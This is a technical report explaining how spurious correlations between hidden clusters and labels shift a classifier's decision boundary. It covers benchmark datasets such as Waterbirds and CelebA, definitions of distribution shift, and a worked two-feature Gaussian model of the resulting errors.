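# Spurious correlation between latent clusters and labels: how it moves a classifier's decision boundary, and how to correct it

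## Classifiers, decision boundaries and hidden clusters

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "waterbird" or "landbird" to a photograph, or "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" to a chest X-ray. Engineers build one by fitting it to examples that people have already labeled. These examples usually also fall into clusters. Some of the bird photographs show water behind the bird and others show forest, and the X-rays come from different hospitals. When a cluster contains far more of one label than the other, a classifier can reach high accuracy by recognizing the cluster, but it then fails on new data in which the cluster and label are no longer associated. Researchers call this association between cluster and label a spurious correlation.

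*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes the real pneumonia case, in which a network based its predictions on markers in the X-ray images instead of on the lungs. Both the markers and the share of patients with pneumonia differed between hospitals. This report covers when a dependence between cluster and label leads to errors on new data, and what can be done about it.

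### Scores and boundaries

A classifier with two labels typically computes a single score s(x), also called the logit, from the input x. A positive score means "waterbird" and a negative score means "landbird". The function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into the probability of "waterbird", so a score of zero means even odds. The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose score is zero.

A picture with two features shows how a cluster can move that boundary. Let u measure how far the bird's body resembles that of a waterbird, with zero as the midpoint between the two kinds, and let v be +1 for a water background and −1 for land. Take a classifier with the score

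s = a·u + b·v, with a greater than zero.

If b is zero, the boundary lies at u = 0 over either background. A positive b moves it to u = −b/a over water and u = +b/a over land. The classifier then mistakes a landbird whose body looks only slightly unlike a waterbird's for a waterbird when it stands in front of a lake, and mistakes a waterbird with a slightly ambiguous body for a landbird when it is in a forest. The boundary displacement, b/a, is the distance between the boundary inside a cluster and where the bird's body alone would put it.

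The body is a core feature here, meaning that its relation to the label stays the same in new data. The background is a cluster feature, which reveals which cluster an example belongs to. The trouble arises because a cluster feature can be quite informative in the training data.

Training sets the values of a and b. The ordinary procedure, empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the parameters that minimize the average loss over the n training examples,

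(1/n) · Σ loss(s(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the label of example i and the loss is a penalty that grows as the score points more firmly to the wrong label. Every example counts equally, and the formula has no term for the cluster. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey of the field, trace the problem partly to that omission: if the cluster predicts the label well, using it lowers the average loss. ERM also presupposes that training examples and later examples come from the same distribution, an assumption that *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) puts first among those that may fail.

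### Four groups of birds

The bird example comes from Waterbirds, a data set that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built to study this failure (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). They cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

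A group is the set of examples that share a label and a cluster, which here is the background, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. The aligned groups, landbirds on land (3,498 training images) and waterbirds on water (1,057), follow the association between label and background. The conflicting groups, landbirds on water (184) and waterbirds on land (56), go against it. The dependence strength, ρ, is the share of examples whose cluster matches their label, which here is 4,555 of 4,795, or 0.95. When labels and clusters are both balanced, a ρ of 0.5 means no dependence.

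A rule that ignores the bird and classifies by the background alone is right on 95% of pictures drawn in the training proportions, but wrong on every picture in the two conflicting groups. This failure shows up in worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any one group, which is zero for this rule.

Trained networks show a less crude version of the same pattern. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ERM and measured 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% in the worst group. The failure barely affects the average because they weighted each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that data, so a 40% error rate among them would lower the average by only about half a point. Training accuracy didn't reveal the failure either, since the network classified the training images perfectly in every group.

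Those measurements date from 2019, and newer ones look similar. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports 57.3% worst-group accuracy for ERM on Waterbirds, and 85.8% after rebalancing the training data with the true group labels. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) tests frozen versions of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and lets them abstain on the images they score least decisively. One version answered on about 91% of the images. Its error rate on those images was 12.6% overall and 30.6% in the worst group.

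The gap between average and worst group matters because the mix of groups can change. The source distribution is the distribution of the labelled training data; the target distribution is that of the data on which people use the classifier. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write both as mixtures of the same groups in different shares:

P_source = Σ α_g·P_g and P_target = Σ β_g·P_g,

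where P_g is the distribution of examples within group g, and α_g and β_g are the shares of that group in source and target. In the Waterbirds training set the two conflicting groups have shares of 3.8% and 1.2%. In the test set each kind of bird appears equally often over land and over water, and the background rule drops from 95% to 50%.

Accuracy on the target is the average of the group accuracies weighted by β_g, so it cannot fall below the worst-group accuracy, whatever the new shares are. This guarantee assumes that the pictures within each group still look as they did before, but a distribution can change in ways other than its group proportions. The bound can also be pessimistic. For example, if a reserve has no waterbirds in its forests, a classifier that fails on that group is no less accurate there as a result.

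### Recorded attributes and latent clusters

A label is what the classifier has to predict, and every training example has one. A cluster is a set of examples that resemble one another in some respect. A cluster is latent, written c, if the data set doesn't record which examples belong to it. Waterbirds records the background of every image, so images with the same type of background form a known cluster. If someone deleted that record, the cluster would become latent.

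Deleting the column would not change the images or the classifier that ERM trains on them, because ERM does not use the column. But the engineer could no longer count the 56 waterbirds on land, compute the accuracy on them, or use a remedy that requires each example's group. Records can also be partial. A hospital may log the site of every X-ray but not the scanner, or a team may annotate a few hundred validation images but not the training set.

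Delzer and Bender point out that group annotations are rarely available in practice, so clusters are usually latent outside research data sets. They also note that validation data often contain the same association as the training data, so average accuracy overstates how well a model will do on data without that association.

### The standard test sets

Research on this problem relies heavily on Waterbirds and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits with recorded attributes. Sagawa and colleagues used CelebA to test for spurious correlation by taking blond hair as the label and gender as the attribute correlated with it. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the group sizes for both datasets.

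| Data set | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
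| CelebA | Woman, blond | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Man, blond | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

The association between gender and hair colour in CelebA occurs naturally in the photographs, and it is lopsided. According to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), 98.0% of the men in the training set are not blond, while only 24.2% of the women are blond, so gender predicts the label much more reliably for men than for women. Counting "man, not blond" and "woman, blond" as matches gives a ρ of only 0.55, compared with 0.44 if gender and hair colour were independent with the same totals. The word "conflicting" also fits awkwardly, since women who are not blond go against the association but are the largest group. Accuracy suffers most for blond men, who make up 0.9% of the training images. A classifier that always answered "not blond" would be right on 85% of the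 training set but wrong on every blond man. The ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% in the worst group.

Colored MNIST, which *Invariant Risk Minimization* introduced, is artificial throughout. It starts from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in grey. The recipe has three steps:

- Give each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
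- Flip that label with probability 0.25 to obtain the final label. The shape of the digit now predicts the label only 75% of the time.
- Colour the digit red or green so that the colour matches the final label in 80% of the images in one training environment (a portion of the data with its own recipe), 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

If the two training environments are equally large, ρ is 0.85 in training and 0.1 in the test, so the association reverses, whereas in Waterbirds it disappears. The recipe draws colours at random, so it sets each group's approximate share of the images but not its exact count. Each aligned group has roughly 42.5% of the training images, and each conflicting group has roughly 7.5%. Papers differ on the total, as *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) gives 30,000 images per training environment, while *Fishr* (2021) describes a batch of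 25,000 as half of the data.

Colour predicts the label better than shape does during training, so a classifier that minimizes training error tends to rely on colour. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments but only 17.1% in the test environment. The same kind of network, given only grey images, reached 73.0% in the test environment, close to the 75% maximum that the flipped labels allow.

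Waterbirds has more than one version. *AIM* (2025) describes a harder one in which every training bird appears on its matching background, so the conflicting groups are empty. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports results on a "Corrected Waterbirds", because some labels in the original are wrong. Even a few wrong labels matter in a group of 56 images.

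### What these test sets can and cannot show

When researchers build an association into a dataset, they know whether it is causal. In Waterbirds, for example, they know that the background does not cause a bird to be a waterbird. They can set ρ to any value and measure how the errors change. They can also make as many conflicting test examples as they need, which Sagawa and colleagues could do for Waterbirds but not for CelebA. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so a worst-group accuracy of 41% on them has a standard error of nearly four percentage points. Differences of two or three points between methods on CelebA are weak evidence unless they recur over many runs, and even repeated runs do not remove the uncertainty from testing on the same 180 faces.

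These datasets show that ordinary training can produce the failure, and the constructed ones also show why. They don't show how common or severe it is in data that nobody arranged. They are also not very reliable for ranking remedies. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared results for 22 methods and found only mild agreement between Waterbirds and CelebA. The best method on Waterbirds came second to last on NICO++, a collection of objects in varied surroundings.

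Their explanation is that the harm depends on the strength of the association, how easily the model can learn the cluster, and how hard the true task is. A model given only greyscale images cannot use the colours in Colored MNIST, however strong the association. When Bell and colleagues added noise to the backgrounds in Waterbirds, the association did less harm although ρ had not changed. On their measure of harm, which compares how well a re-weighted model and an ERM model predict the worst test group, CelebA scores 2.39 and Waterbirds 1.32, the reverse of the order the data sets' ρ values would suggest. Part of that harm probably comes from the scarcity of one label rather than from clusters. Yang and colleagues class both data sets as mixtures of spurious correlation and label scarcity, and *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that balancing the labels alone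 removes most of the difficulty.

Lynch and colleagues also object that the usual datasets pair one background with one label. In the field, several species may share several habitats and then all move with the season. *SpurLens* (2025) warns that a multimodal language model may do poorly on Waterbirds because the pasted images look unnatural, whatever the background. Most of these tests also specify the suspect feature in advance. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) instead examined large vision-language models on a wider range of spurious correlations, and the best of those it tested in mid-2025 reached 37.9% accuracy. The questions were deliberately difficult, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

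Waterbirds makes tuning easier than it would be on ordinary data, because its validation set, which researchers use to choose their settings, is balanced like the test set. The validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, but would have contained about 14 if Sagawa and colleagues had split off the same number of images in the training proportions. They say that tuning for the worst group would then be harder and noisier. An engineer with ordinary data has a similarly small group to tune on, and usually doesn't know which images belong to it.

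## When a dependence between cluster and label is spurious

In Waterbirds, the background is easy to identify as a shortcut because its association with the label disappears in the test set. With ordinary data, an engineer sees only that a cluster is associated with a label, and has to judge whether a classifier may use that association. This depends on both the training data and the data the classifier will later be used on.

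### Dependence in the training data

A label y and a cluster c are dependent when, for at least one combination of the two,

p(y, c) ≠ p(y)·p(c).

A cluster and a label are dependent when knowing the cluster changes the probability of the label. In the Waterbirds training set, 23% of all images show waterbirds, but the share is 85% among images with a water background and 1.6% among images with a land background. If bird and background were independent, about 288 training images would show waterbirds on water, instead of 1,057.

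Some definitions of spurious correlation require only dependence. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, counts a label *y* and an attribute *a* as spuriously correlated whenever p(y|a) differs from p(y). It separates this from the question of which correlations the trained model relies on. This definition is useful for listing candidates, but it is very broad. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) analysed a small artificial grammar that generates restaurant reviews and found that single words correlate with a review's sentiment in all but perfectly balanced cases. He concludes that dependence is necessary for a spurious correlation but not sufficient.

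A dependence can also be useful while it lasts. In the training environments of Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label better than shape does. If later images came from the same environments, a classifier that ignored colour would lose at least ten points of accuracy.

### The change that does the damage

Suppose that the input x reveals the cluster, as a photograph reveals its background. Write the two labels as 1 and 0. Bayes' rule, applied within the cluster, then gives

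log [p(1|x) / p(0|x)] = log [p(x|1,c) / p(x|0,c)] + log [p(1|c) / p(0|c)].

The left-hand side is the score of the best possible classifier. The first term on the right measures how much more typical the picture is of waterbirds than of landbirds, among pictures with that background. The second term is the base rate of the label in the cluster, as log-odds. The frequency of the cluster, p(c), does not appear in the equation.

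Now let the target differ from the source in p(y,c), while p(x|y,c) stays fixed: waterbirds on land look the same as before, but there are more or fewer of them. The first term then keeps its value, and the best score in cluster c changes by

Δ_c = log [p_target(1|c) / p_target(0|c)] − log [p_source(1|c) / p_source(0|c)].

A dependence between cluster and label is spurious, for a given source and target, when

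- p(y,c) ≠ p(y)·p(c) in the source,
- p(x|y,c) is the same in source and target, and
- Δ_c is not the same for every cluster.

The condition on Δ_c distinguishes a changed association from a changed label frequency. If the odds of a waterbird halved on both backgrounds, Δ_c would be the same for both, and applying the same correction to every score would fix the classifier. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, distinguish the two similarly by requiring p(y) to stay fixed. They prove that a classifier can be nearly perfect on the source and still fail on a target that differs only in the association between clusters and labels.

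They also show that the average loss is the same on every such target if, among examples with the same label, the score has the same distribution in every cluster. That loss can still be high, since a classifier that guesses at random also meets the condition. When the condition fails, the loss on the target can differ from the loss on the source by at most the largest difference in average loss between any two clusters within each label, averaged over the labels. For the rule that classifies birds by background alone, with errors as the loss, this bound is 1, so it gives no guarantee.

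### A worked example

*A generalized approach to label shift* (Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2025) gives a medical example with two clusters, patients up to 40 years old and patients over 40. In the source population, 20% of the younger patients and 40% of the older ones have a disease. In the target population, the figures are 10% and 50%, perhaps because prevention among the elderly is poor there. Both age groups are equally large, so 30% of all patients are ill in each population, and monitoring only the overall rate would not reveal the change.

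The change still reverses some diagnoses. Suppose an older patient's symptoms are 1.2 times as common among the ill as among the healthy of the same age. In the source, the odds of disease are (0.4/0.6) × 1.2 = 0.8, a probability of 44%, so the best prediction is "healthy". In the target, the odds are 1.2, a probability of 55%, so the best prediction is "ill". For a younger patient whose symptoms are six times as common among the ill, the probability falls from 60% in the source to 40% in the target, and the best prediction changes from "ill" to "healthy".

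By contrast, a clinic where only the age mix changes needs no correction. Suppose older patients go from 50% to 80% of the total, while the rates of disease within the two age groups stay at 20% and 40%. The overall rate rises from 30% to 36%, but the older patient with weak symptoms still has a 44% probability of disease. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk prove the general result that if p(x|y,c) and p(y|c) stay fixed and the classifier sees the cluster, a change in p(c) leaves p(y|x,c) unchanged, so the best rule on the source is still the best on the target. An engineer who noticed the higher overall rate and raised every patient's odds in proportion would move this patient to 51% and make the correct rule wrong.

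This result concerns the best possible rule, and a trained classifier may fall short of it where it has seen few examples. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) therefore studies changes in p(c) separately. It distinguishes clusters that are rare in training from clusters that are missing, and uses "spurious correlation" only for changes in p(y|c). For a missing cluster, p(y|c) is undefined in the source distribution, so there is no source-optimal rule to carry over.

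The result also holds only if the input reveals the cluster. Suppose the clinic does not record age, and a symptom occurs in 60% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones at any age. A patient with the symptom has a 46% probability of disease in the original mix and 53% in the older one. The best rule changes even though nothing has changed within either age group, because the probability for a patient of unknown age averages over the patient's possible ages.

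Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, study this situation. In their example, a team trains a model at one hospital and wants to use it at another, whose patients differ in income and other circumstances that the features may not show. They write the best rule for the target as

p_target(y|x) = Σ_c p(y|x,c)·p_target(c|x).

The first factor stays fixed, so the rule can change only if p(c|x), the probability that an input belongs to each cluster, changes. If x determines the cluster, p(c|x) equals 1 for that cluster before and after the change, so the rule stays the same. A photograph nearly determines its background in this way, but an X-ray is far from determining the patient's income.

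### Related kinds of distribution change

Researchers classify changes between training and test data by what stays fixed. The two older categories are covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the probability of a label given the input does not, and label shift, in which the label frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each label does not. Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025) explain in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* why neither fits many medical problems. Covariate shift makes causal sense if the features cause the disease, and label shift if the disease causes the features. When the features are age and symptoms, neither assumption fits, because symptoms do not cause the disease and the disease does not cause the patient's age.

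Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, proposed sparse joint shift for such cases. The joint distribution of the label and a few features changes, but the distribution of the remaining features given those stays the same. In their example, a model predicts which customers will leave a company. Two years later, more customers leave in some states and fewer in others, but within each state, the other features of those who leave and those who stay are distributed as before. The group-label shift of Cheng and colleagues imposes the same condition, with the group in place of the few features. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk introduced conditional probability shift, the case of sparse joint shift in which p(y|c) changes.

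In the table, c stands for the features or the hidden subgroup that shift, and the last column assumes that x reveals c.

| Kind of change | What changes | What stays fixed | Change in the best log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y∣x) | None |
| Label shift | p(y) | p(x∣y) | The same for every input |
| Sparse joint shift, group-label shift | p(y,c) | p(x∣y,c) | Δ_c, which may be zero |
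| Conditional probability shift | p(y∣c), and possibly p(c) | p(x∣y,c) | Δ_c, not zero in every cluster |
| Correlation shift (the definition of Yi and colleagues) | p(c∣y) | p(y) and p(x∣y,c) | Δ_c, usually different between clusters |
| Latent subgroup shift | p(c), with c unrecorded | p(x,y∣c) | None |

These kinds of shift overlap. *Sparse Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (Tasche, 2023) shows that label shift is sparse joint shift with an empty set of shifted features, and that covariate shift and sparse joint shift can hold at the same time. Both hold for the clinic where the only change is that patients are older, provided that the clinic records age. The spurious dependence defined above is a kind of conditional probability shift, but it excludes changes that move the log-odds by the same amount in every cluster.

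Whether p(y|c) changes also depends on what counts as a cluster. Suppose two hospitals use the same scanner, and 30% of the patients X-rayed at one and 5% at the other have pneumonia. If each hospital supplies half of the images, 17.5% of the images from that scanner show pneumonia. If the first hospital comes to supply 90%, the figure rises to 27.5%. This shift changes only p(c) if the clusters are hospitals, but it changes p(y|c) if they are scanners. A classifier trained before the change will have the wrong base rate afterward if it can recognize the scanner but not the hospital.

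Finer clusters make it easier to satisfy the requirement that p(x|y,c) stays fixed, because less variation remains within each one. Chen and colleagues note that if c includes every feature, sparse joint shift covers any change, and unlabelled data can no longer be used to determine how the labels changed. The definition is therefore informative only when c is much coarser than the whole input.

### Two meanings of "spurious"

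Under the definition above, a dependence is spurious because it is unstable. Statisticians usually use the term for "correlations that do not imply causation" (*The Clever Hans Mirage*), which include coincidences and pairs of variables that share a common cause. For *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) read 287 machine-learning papers to see how they used the term. Only 12 used it in a causal sense. About 44% called a correlation spurious because it would not hold on new data, and 36% because it was irrelevant to the task. Other reasons were that the correlation was socially harmful or that a person would not use it, and many papers gave more than one reason.

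Bell and Wang describe a correlation that is spurious in only one of the two senses. Tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, so the correlation between them is spurious in the statistical sense. But it is stable, and a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well.

An association can also be causal, at least in part, and still be unstable. Age plausibly contributes to many diseases, but the share of older patients who are ill depends on prevention and can differ between two populations, as in Teisseyre and Mielniczuk's example.

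Eisenstein offers a way to reconcile the senses. Complex systems consist of fairly independent parts, and a move to new data usually alters only a few of them. A correlation that depends on how often things happen to occur together is therefore more likely to break than one that rests on a direct cause. This is a reason to suspect non-causal correlations, though it is only a tendency, as the moonlight example shows. Accuracy on new data depends on whether a correlation is stable, which causal knowledge helps to predict. Someone who plans to intervene needs the causal sense, because blocking the moonlight would not lower the tide.

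### Hard cases

In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues (2018), which Bell and Wang recount, the network had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in different positions, so its position identified the hospital. If pneumonia is more common among one hospital's patients, knowing the hospital makes a classifier more accurate, provided it is used at the same hospitals with the same patient populations.

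By the definition, the dependence is not spurious for that use. It becomes spurious if the hospitals start admitting different patients, or if the network is used at a third hospital where technicians place the token in the same corner but pneumonia is rare. Whether a correlation in the training data is spurious therefore depends on the target.

Sicker patients may also have more advanced pneumonia, which looks different on an X-ray. The definition allows for this, since p(x|y,c) may differ between clusters as long as it does not change between source and target. Cheng and colleagues likewise allow for age groups whose symptoms differ in severity. But if an epidemic brought a more severe pneumonia to the same hospital, p(x|y,c) would also change, and correcting the base rates would not be enough.

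A dependence between cluster and label is genuine when the cluster is part of what the label means. Eisenstein compares two words in a positive review, "the pizza was amazing". It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, so "pizza" could stop predicting praise, but it is hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "film" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

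Negation is harder to classify. Suppose the cluster is the sentences that contain a negation, and most of them are negative in the training reviews. On another website, writers may use negation as often for praise ("wasn't disappointing at all") as for criticism. The base rate p(y|c) changes, so the dependence is spurious under the definition, even though the sentiment of a sentence depends on whether it contains a "not". In Eisenstein's grammar, when negation and adjectives are perfectly balanced, neither predicts the sentiment by itself, although changing either one reverses it.

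In the formula for the best score, the only spurious term, and the only one that needs correcting, is the base rate of negative reviews among negated sentences. The meaning of "delicious" after "not" is captured by the other term, p(x|y,c), which stays fixed. Making the classifier ignore negation would remove that meaning along with the spurious base rate. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) makes the related point that predictions should be required to ignore a feature only when the label does not depend on it, and in language tasks the label often does.

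Sometimes the meaning of the label rules out a group. If the label is "flooded field" and the cluster is "no water visible", there are no positive examples to collect. The harder version of Waterbirds also has empty groups, but the missing birds exist and may appear in later data. A table of counts shows a zero in both cases, so the engineer has to know what the label means to tell them apart.

People decide what a label means, sometimes with little thought. Bell and Wang show an image of a person holding up a fish, taken from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The image is labelled "tench", which is the kind of fish. Only the fish counts as relevant, because ImageNet has a label for the tench but none for the angler.

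Suppose that cows stand on grass in every collection of photographs that an engineer can find. Comparing those collections cannot show the association changing, and a later section discusses the limits of what data alone can establish. The association can still be spurious, because the definition does not require the change to have happened already. The definition does require a target, so calling the association spurious is a prediction about the places where people will use the classifier.

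Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely specify the distributions in which a correlation must hold to avoid being called spurious. They point out that requiring it to hold in all distributions would make every correlation spurious, since one can always construct a distribution in which it fails. Even limiting the set to "natural" changes leaves room for choice, because cows may still stand on grass in photographs from another city but not in those from another continent. Yi and colleagues do specify their target, which is every distribution with the same label frequencies and the same appearance within groups, regardless of how clusters and labels are related. That set includes a distribution in which all cows stand on sand. A classifier for Irish farms doesn't need that much protection, but one that people will use anywhere may.

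## How far the dependence moves the best possible boundary

Bayes' rule gives the amount a cluster adds to the best score. The way features vary within each group determines how far this moves the boundary and how many examples end up on the wrong side of it. A model with two normally distributed features is simple enough to work out in full. Figures without a named source were calculated from that model for this report.

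### A model with two features

Let the label y and the cluster c each be +1 or −1, with both values equally common, and let them match with probability ρ. In the bird example, y = +1 means "waterbird" and c = +1 means "water background". The classifier sees two features,

x₁ ~ N(yμ, σ²) and x₂ ~ N(cν, 1),

where N(m, s²) is the normal distribution with mean m and variance s². Once y and c are given, the two features are independent.

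The core feature, x₁, has mean μ for waterbirds and −μ for landbirds on either background. The cluster feature, x₂, predicts the background more accurately as ν grows. At ν = 0 it contains no information about the background, and at ν = 3 its sign gives the right background 99.9% of the time.

This is a small version of a simulation in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), which used 100 core features and 100 cluster features. Averaging each set loses no information about the label, and with the paper's default settings it gives μ = σ = 1 and ν = 10. The simulation also set ρ to 0.9, so the worked example below gives the best that any classifier could do on its data. Later papers use the same kind of mixture. One of them, *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*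 (2022), also allows one label to be more common than the other.

### Why the boundary is S-shaped

The core feature depends only on the label and the cluster feature only on the cluster, so their contributions to the log-odds add up. For the core feature, the logarithm of the ratio of the two normal densities is

[(x₁ + μ)² − (x₁ − μ)²] / (2σ²) = 2μx₁/σ².

For the cluster feature, each label is a mixture. A share ρ of the waterbirds are over water, where x₂ averages ν, and the rest are over land, where it averages −ν. Landbirds have the opposite shares. Taking the ratio of the two mixtures and cancelling the common factors gives the second term of the best score:

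s(x) = 2μx₁/σ² + log[(ρe^(2νx₂) + 1 − ρ) / ((1 − ρ)e^(2νx₂) + ρ)].

Setting the score to zero gives the boundary,

x₁ = −(σ²/2μ) · log[(ρe^(2νx₂) + 1 − ρ) / ((1 − ρ)e^(2νx₂) + ρ)].

At x₂ = 0 the logarithm is zero, and so is x₁. As x₂ increases, the fraction rises towards ρ/(1 − ρ) but never exceeds it. As x₂ decreases, the fraction falls towards the inverse of that value. The boundary is therefore a curve shaped like an S, which levels off inside each cluster at a displacement of

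d = σ²·logit(ρ)/(2μ), where logit(ρ) = log[ρ/(1 − ρ)].

The curve's displacement levels off because the background is only indirect evidence about the bird. If nine in ten birds over water are waterbirds, then a picture that certainly shows water favours "waterbird" by nine to one, and a more obvious lake adds no further evidence. *Complexity Matters* (2024) derives the same limit for a model that uses only the cluster features. Its best output is ±logit(ρ), with the sign of the label that the cluster suggests. At ν = 3 and ρ = 0.9, the curve reaches 99% of its full displacement by x₂ = 1, well short of the cluster's centre at 3.

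The limit also agrees with a general result by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) in *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*. They show that if the input reveals the cluster, the rule with the best accuracy averaged equally over the groups subtracts the logarithm of each group's share from the score of the corresponding label. In this model, the subtraction removes logit(ρ) and leaves only the core term. In practice, this requires estimates of the group shares. A later section discusses how to adapt to new shares.

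When one label is rarer, the boundary moves by a different amount in each cluster. In the Waterbirds training set, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 62 to 1 over land, so the best rule answers "waterbird" there only if the evidence from the bird's body favors it by more than 62 to 1. Over water, waterbirds outnumber landbirds by only 5.7 to 1. As log-odds of "waterbird", the offsets are −4.13 over land and +1.75 over water. The scarcity of waterbirds contributes −1.20 to both, and the dependence on the background contributes about −2.94 over land and +2.94 over water, a magnitude equal to logit(0.95). Both effects therefore count against the correct label for waterbirds on land, but they partly cancel for landbirds on water.

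### The cost in errors

Suppose μ = σ = 1, ρ = 0.9 and the clusters are far enough apart that x₂ effectively reveals c. Since logit(0.9) is 2.20, the displacement is 1.10. The best rule then classifies a bird over water as a waterbird whenever x₁ is above −1.10. Landbirds have an average x₁ of −1, so this rule misclassifies more than half of those over water.

Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The error rates are

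- Φ(−(μ + d)/σ) = Φ(−2.10), or 1.8%, in the aligned groups,
- Φ((d − μ)/σ) = Φ(0.10), or 54%, in the conflicting groups.

The average error rate in the source distribution is 0.9 × 1.8% + 0.1 × 53.9%, or 7.0%. A rule that ignores the cluster and puts the boundary at x₁ = 0 misclassifies Φ(−1), or 15.9%, of every group. Using the cluster more than halves the error rate on the source.

The table repeats the calculation for other dependence strengths. The last column applies the same classifier to a target where cluster and label are independent.

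| Source ρ | Displacement | Aligned error | Conflicting error | Average at source | Average at target ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 11.5% | 21.3% | 15.4% | 16.4% |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 6.1% | 32.6% | 12.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.8% | 53.9% | 7.0% | 27.9% |
| 0.95 | 1.47 | 0.7% | 68.2% | 4.0% | 34.4% |
| 0.99 | 2.30 | 0.05% | 90.3% | 1.0% | 45.2% |

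The last two columns move in opposite directions. As the dependence grows, an engineer who tests only on source data will see the classifier improve, even though it is getting worse on a target without the dependence. A weak dependence does little harm, since a ρ of 0.6 lowers accuracy on the balanced target by half a percentage point.

### When the boundary stays put, and when it moves too far

The displacement is zero if ρ = 0.5 or ν = 0, because in either case the numerator and denominator inside the logarithm are equal for every x₂. When ν = 0, the features reveal nothing about the cluster, just as greyscale copies of Colored MNIST reveal nothing about colour.

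Between these extremes, a faint cluster feature still does harm, but less than a clear one. At ν = 1, where x₂ indicates the background as noisily as x₁ indicates the bird, the best rule misclassifies about 9% of aligned examples and 35% of conflicting ones. Its average error on the source is about 11%.

A good core feature also limits the harm. What matters is the displacement relative to the distance μ between a label's mean and the midpoint, which is

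d/μ = σ²·logit(ρ)/(2μ²).

If μ is 3 instead of 1 and ρ is still 0.9, the displacement falls to 0.37. The conflicting groups then have an error rate of 0.4%, three times that of the rule that ignores the cluster. The larger μ keeps this rate low because the bird's body provides stronger evidence, so the same base rate moves the boundary less, and because fewer birds lie near the boundary.

If the displacement exceeds μ, the boundary passes the mean of the conflicting group. More than half of the group is then on the wrong side, so the classifier does worse than chance there. With clearly visible clusters, this happens when

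logit(ρ) > 2μ²/σ².

For μ = σ = 1, the best rule does worse than chance on conflicting examples when ρ exceeds 0.88. At a ρ of 0.95, it avoids this only if the core feature alone would classify at least 89% of examples correctly, and at a ρ of 0.99, only if the core feature would classify at least 94% correctly. More training data would not help, because these figures already describe the best rule for the source distribution.

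### What a change of proportions does to the average

If the classifier from the worked example stays fixed and only the target's dependence strength, ρ, changes, the error rate within each group stays the same. The average error therefore changes linearly with ρ, from 1.8% when every example is aligned to 53.9% when none is. It is 28% at a ρ of 0.5 and 49% at 0.1. The rule that ignores the cluster has an average error of 16% at every ρ. *Beyond Invariance* (2022) calls a rule "risk-invariant" if its average loss is the same on every target under consideration.

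The two rules have the same error rate at a target ρ of about 0.73. An engineer who expects the dependence to weaken from 0.9 to 0.8 would therefore still do better on average with the displaced boundary. At a target ρ of 0.1, where the association is reversed, the best rule displaces the boundary in the opposite direction. It again errs on only 7% of cases, which is better than ignoring the cluster, but finding it requires information about the target.

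If nothing is known about the target, there is a good argument for ignoring the cluster. The worse of the aligned and conflicting error rates is at least their mean, which is the average error on a target with ρ = 0.5. On that target, no rule does better than using the core feature alone, which gives an error of 15.9% in this model. So no rule, whether its boundary is straight or curved, can bring the worst-group error below 15.9%.

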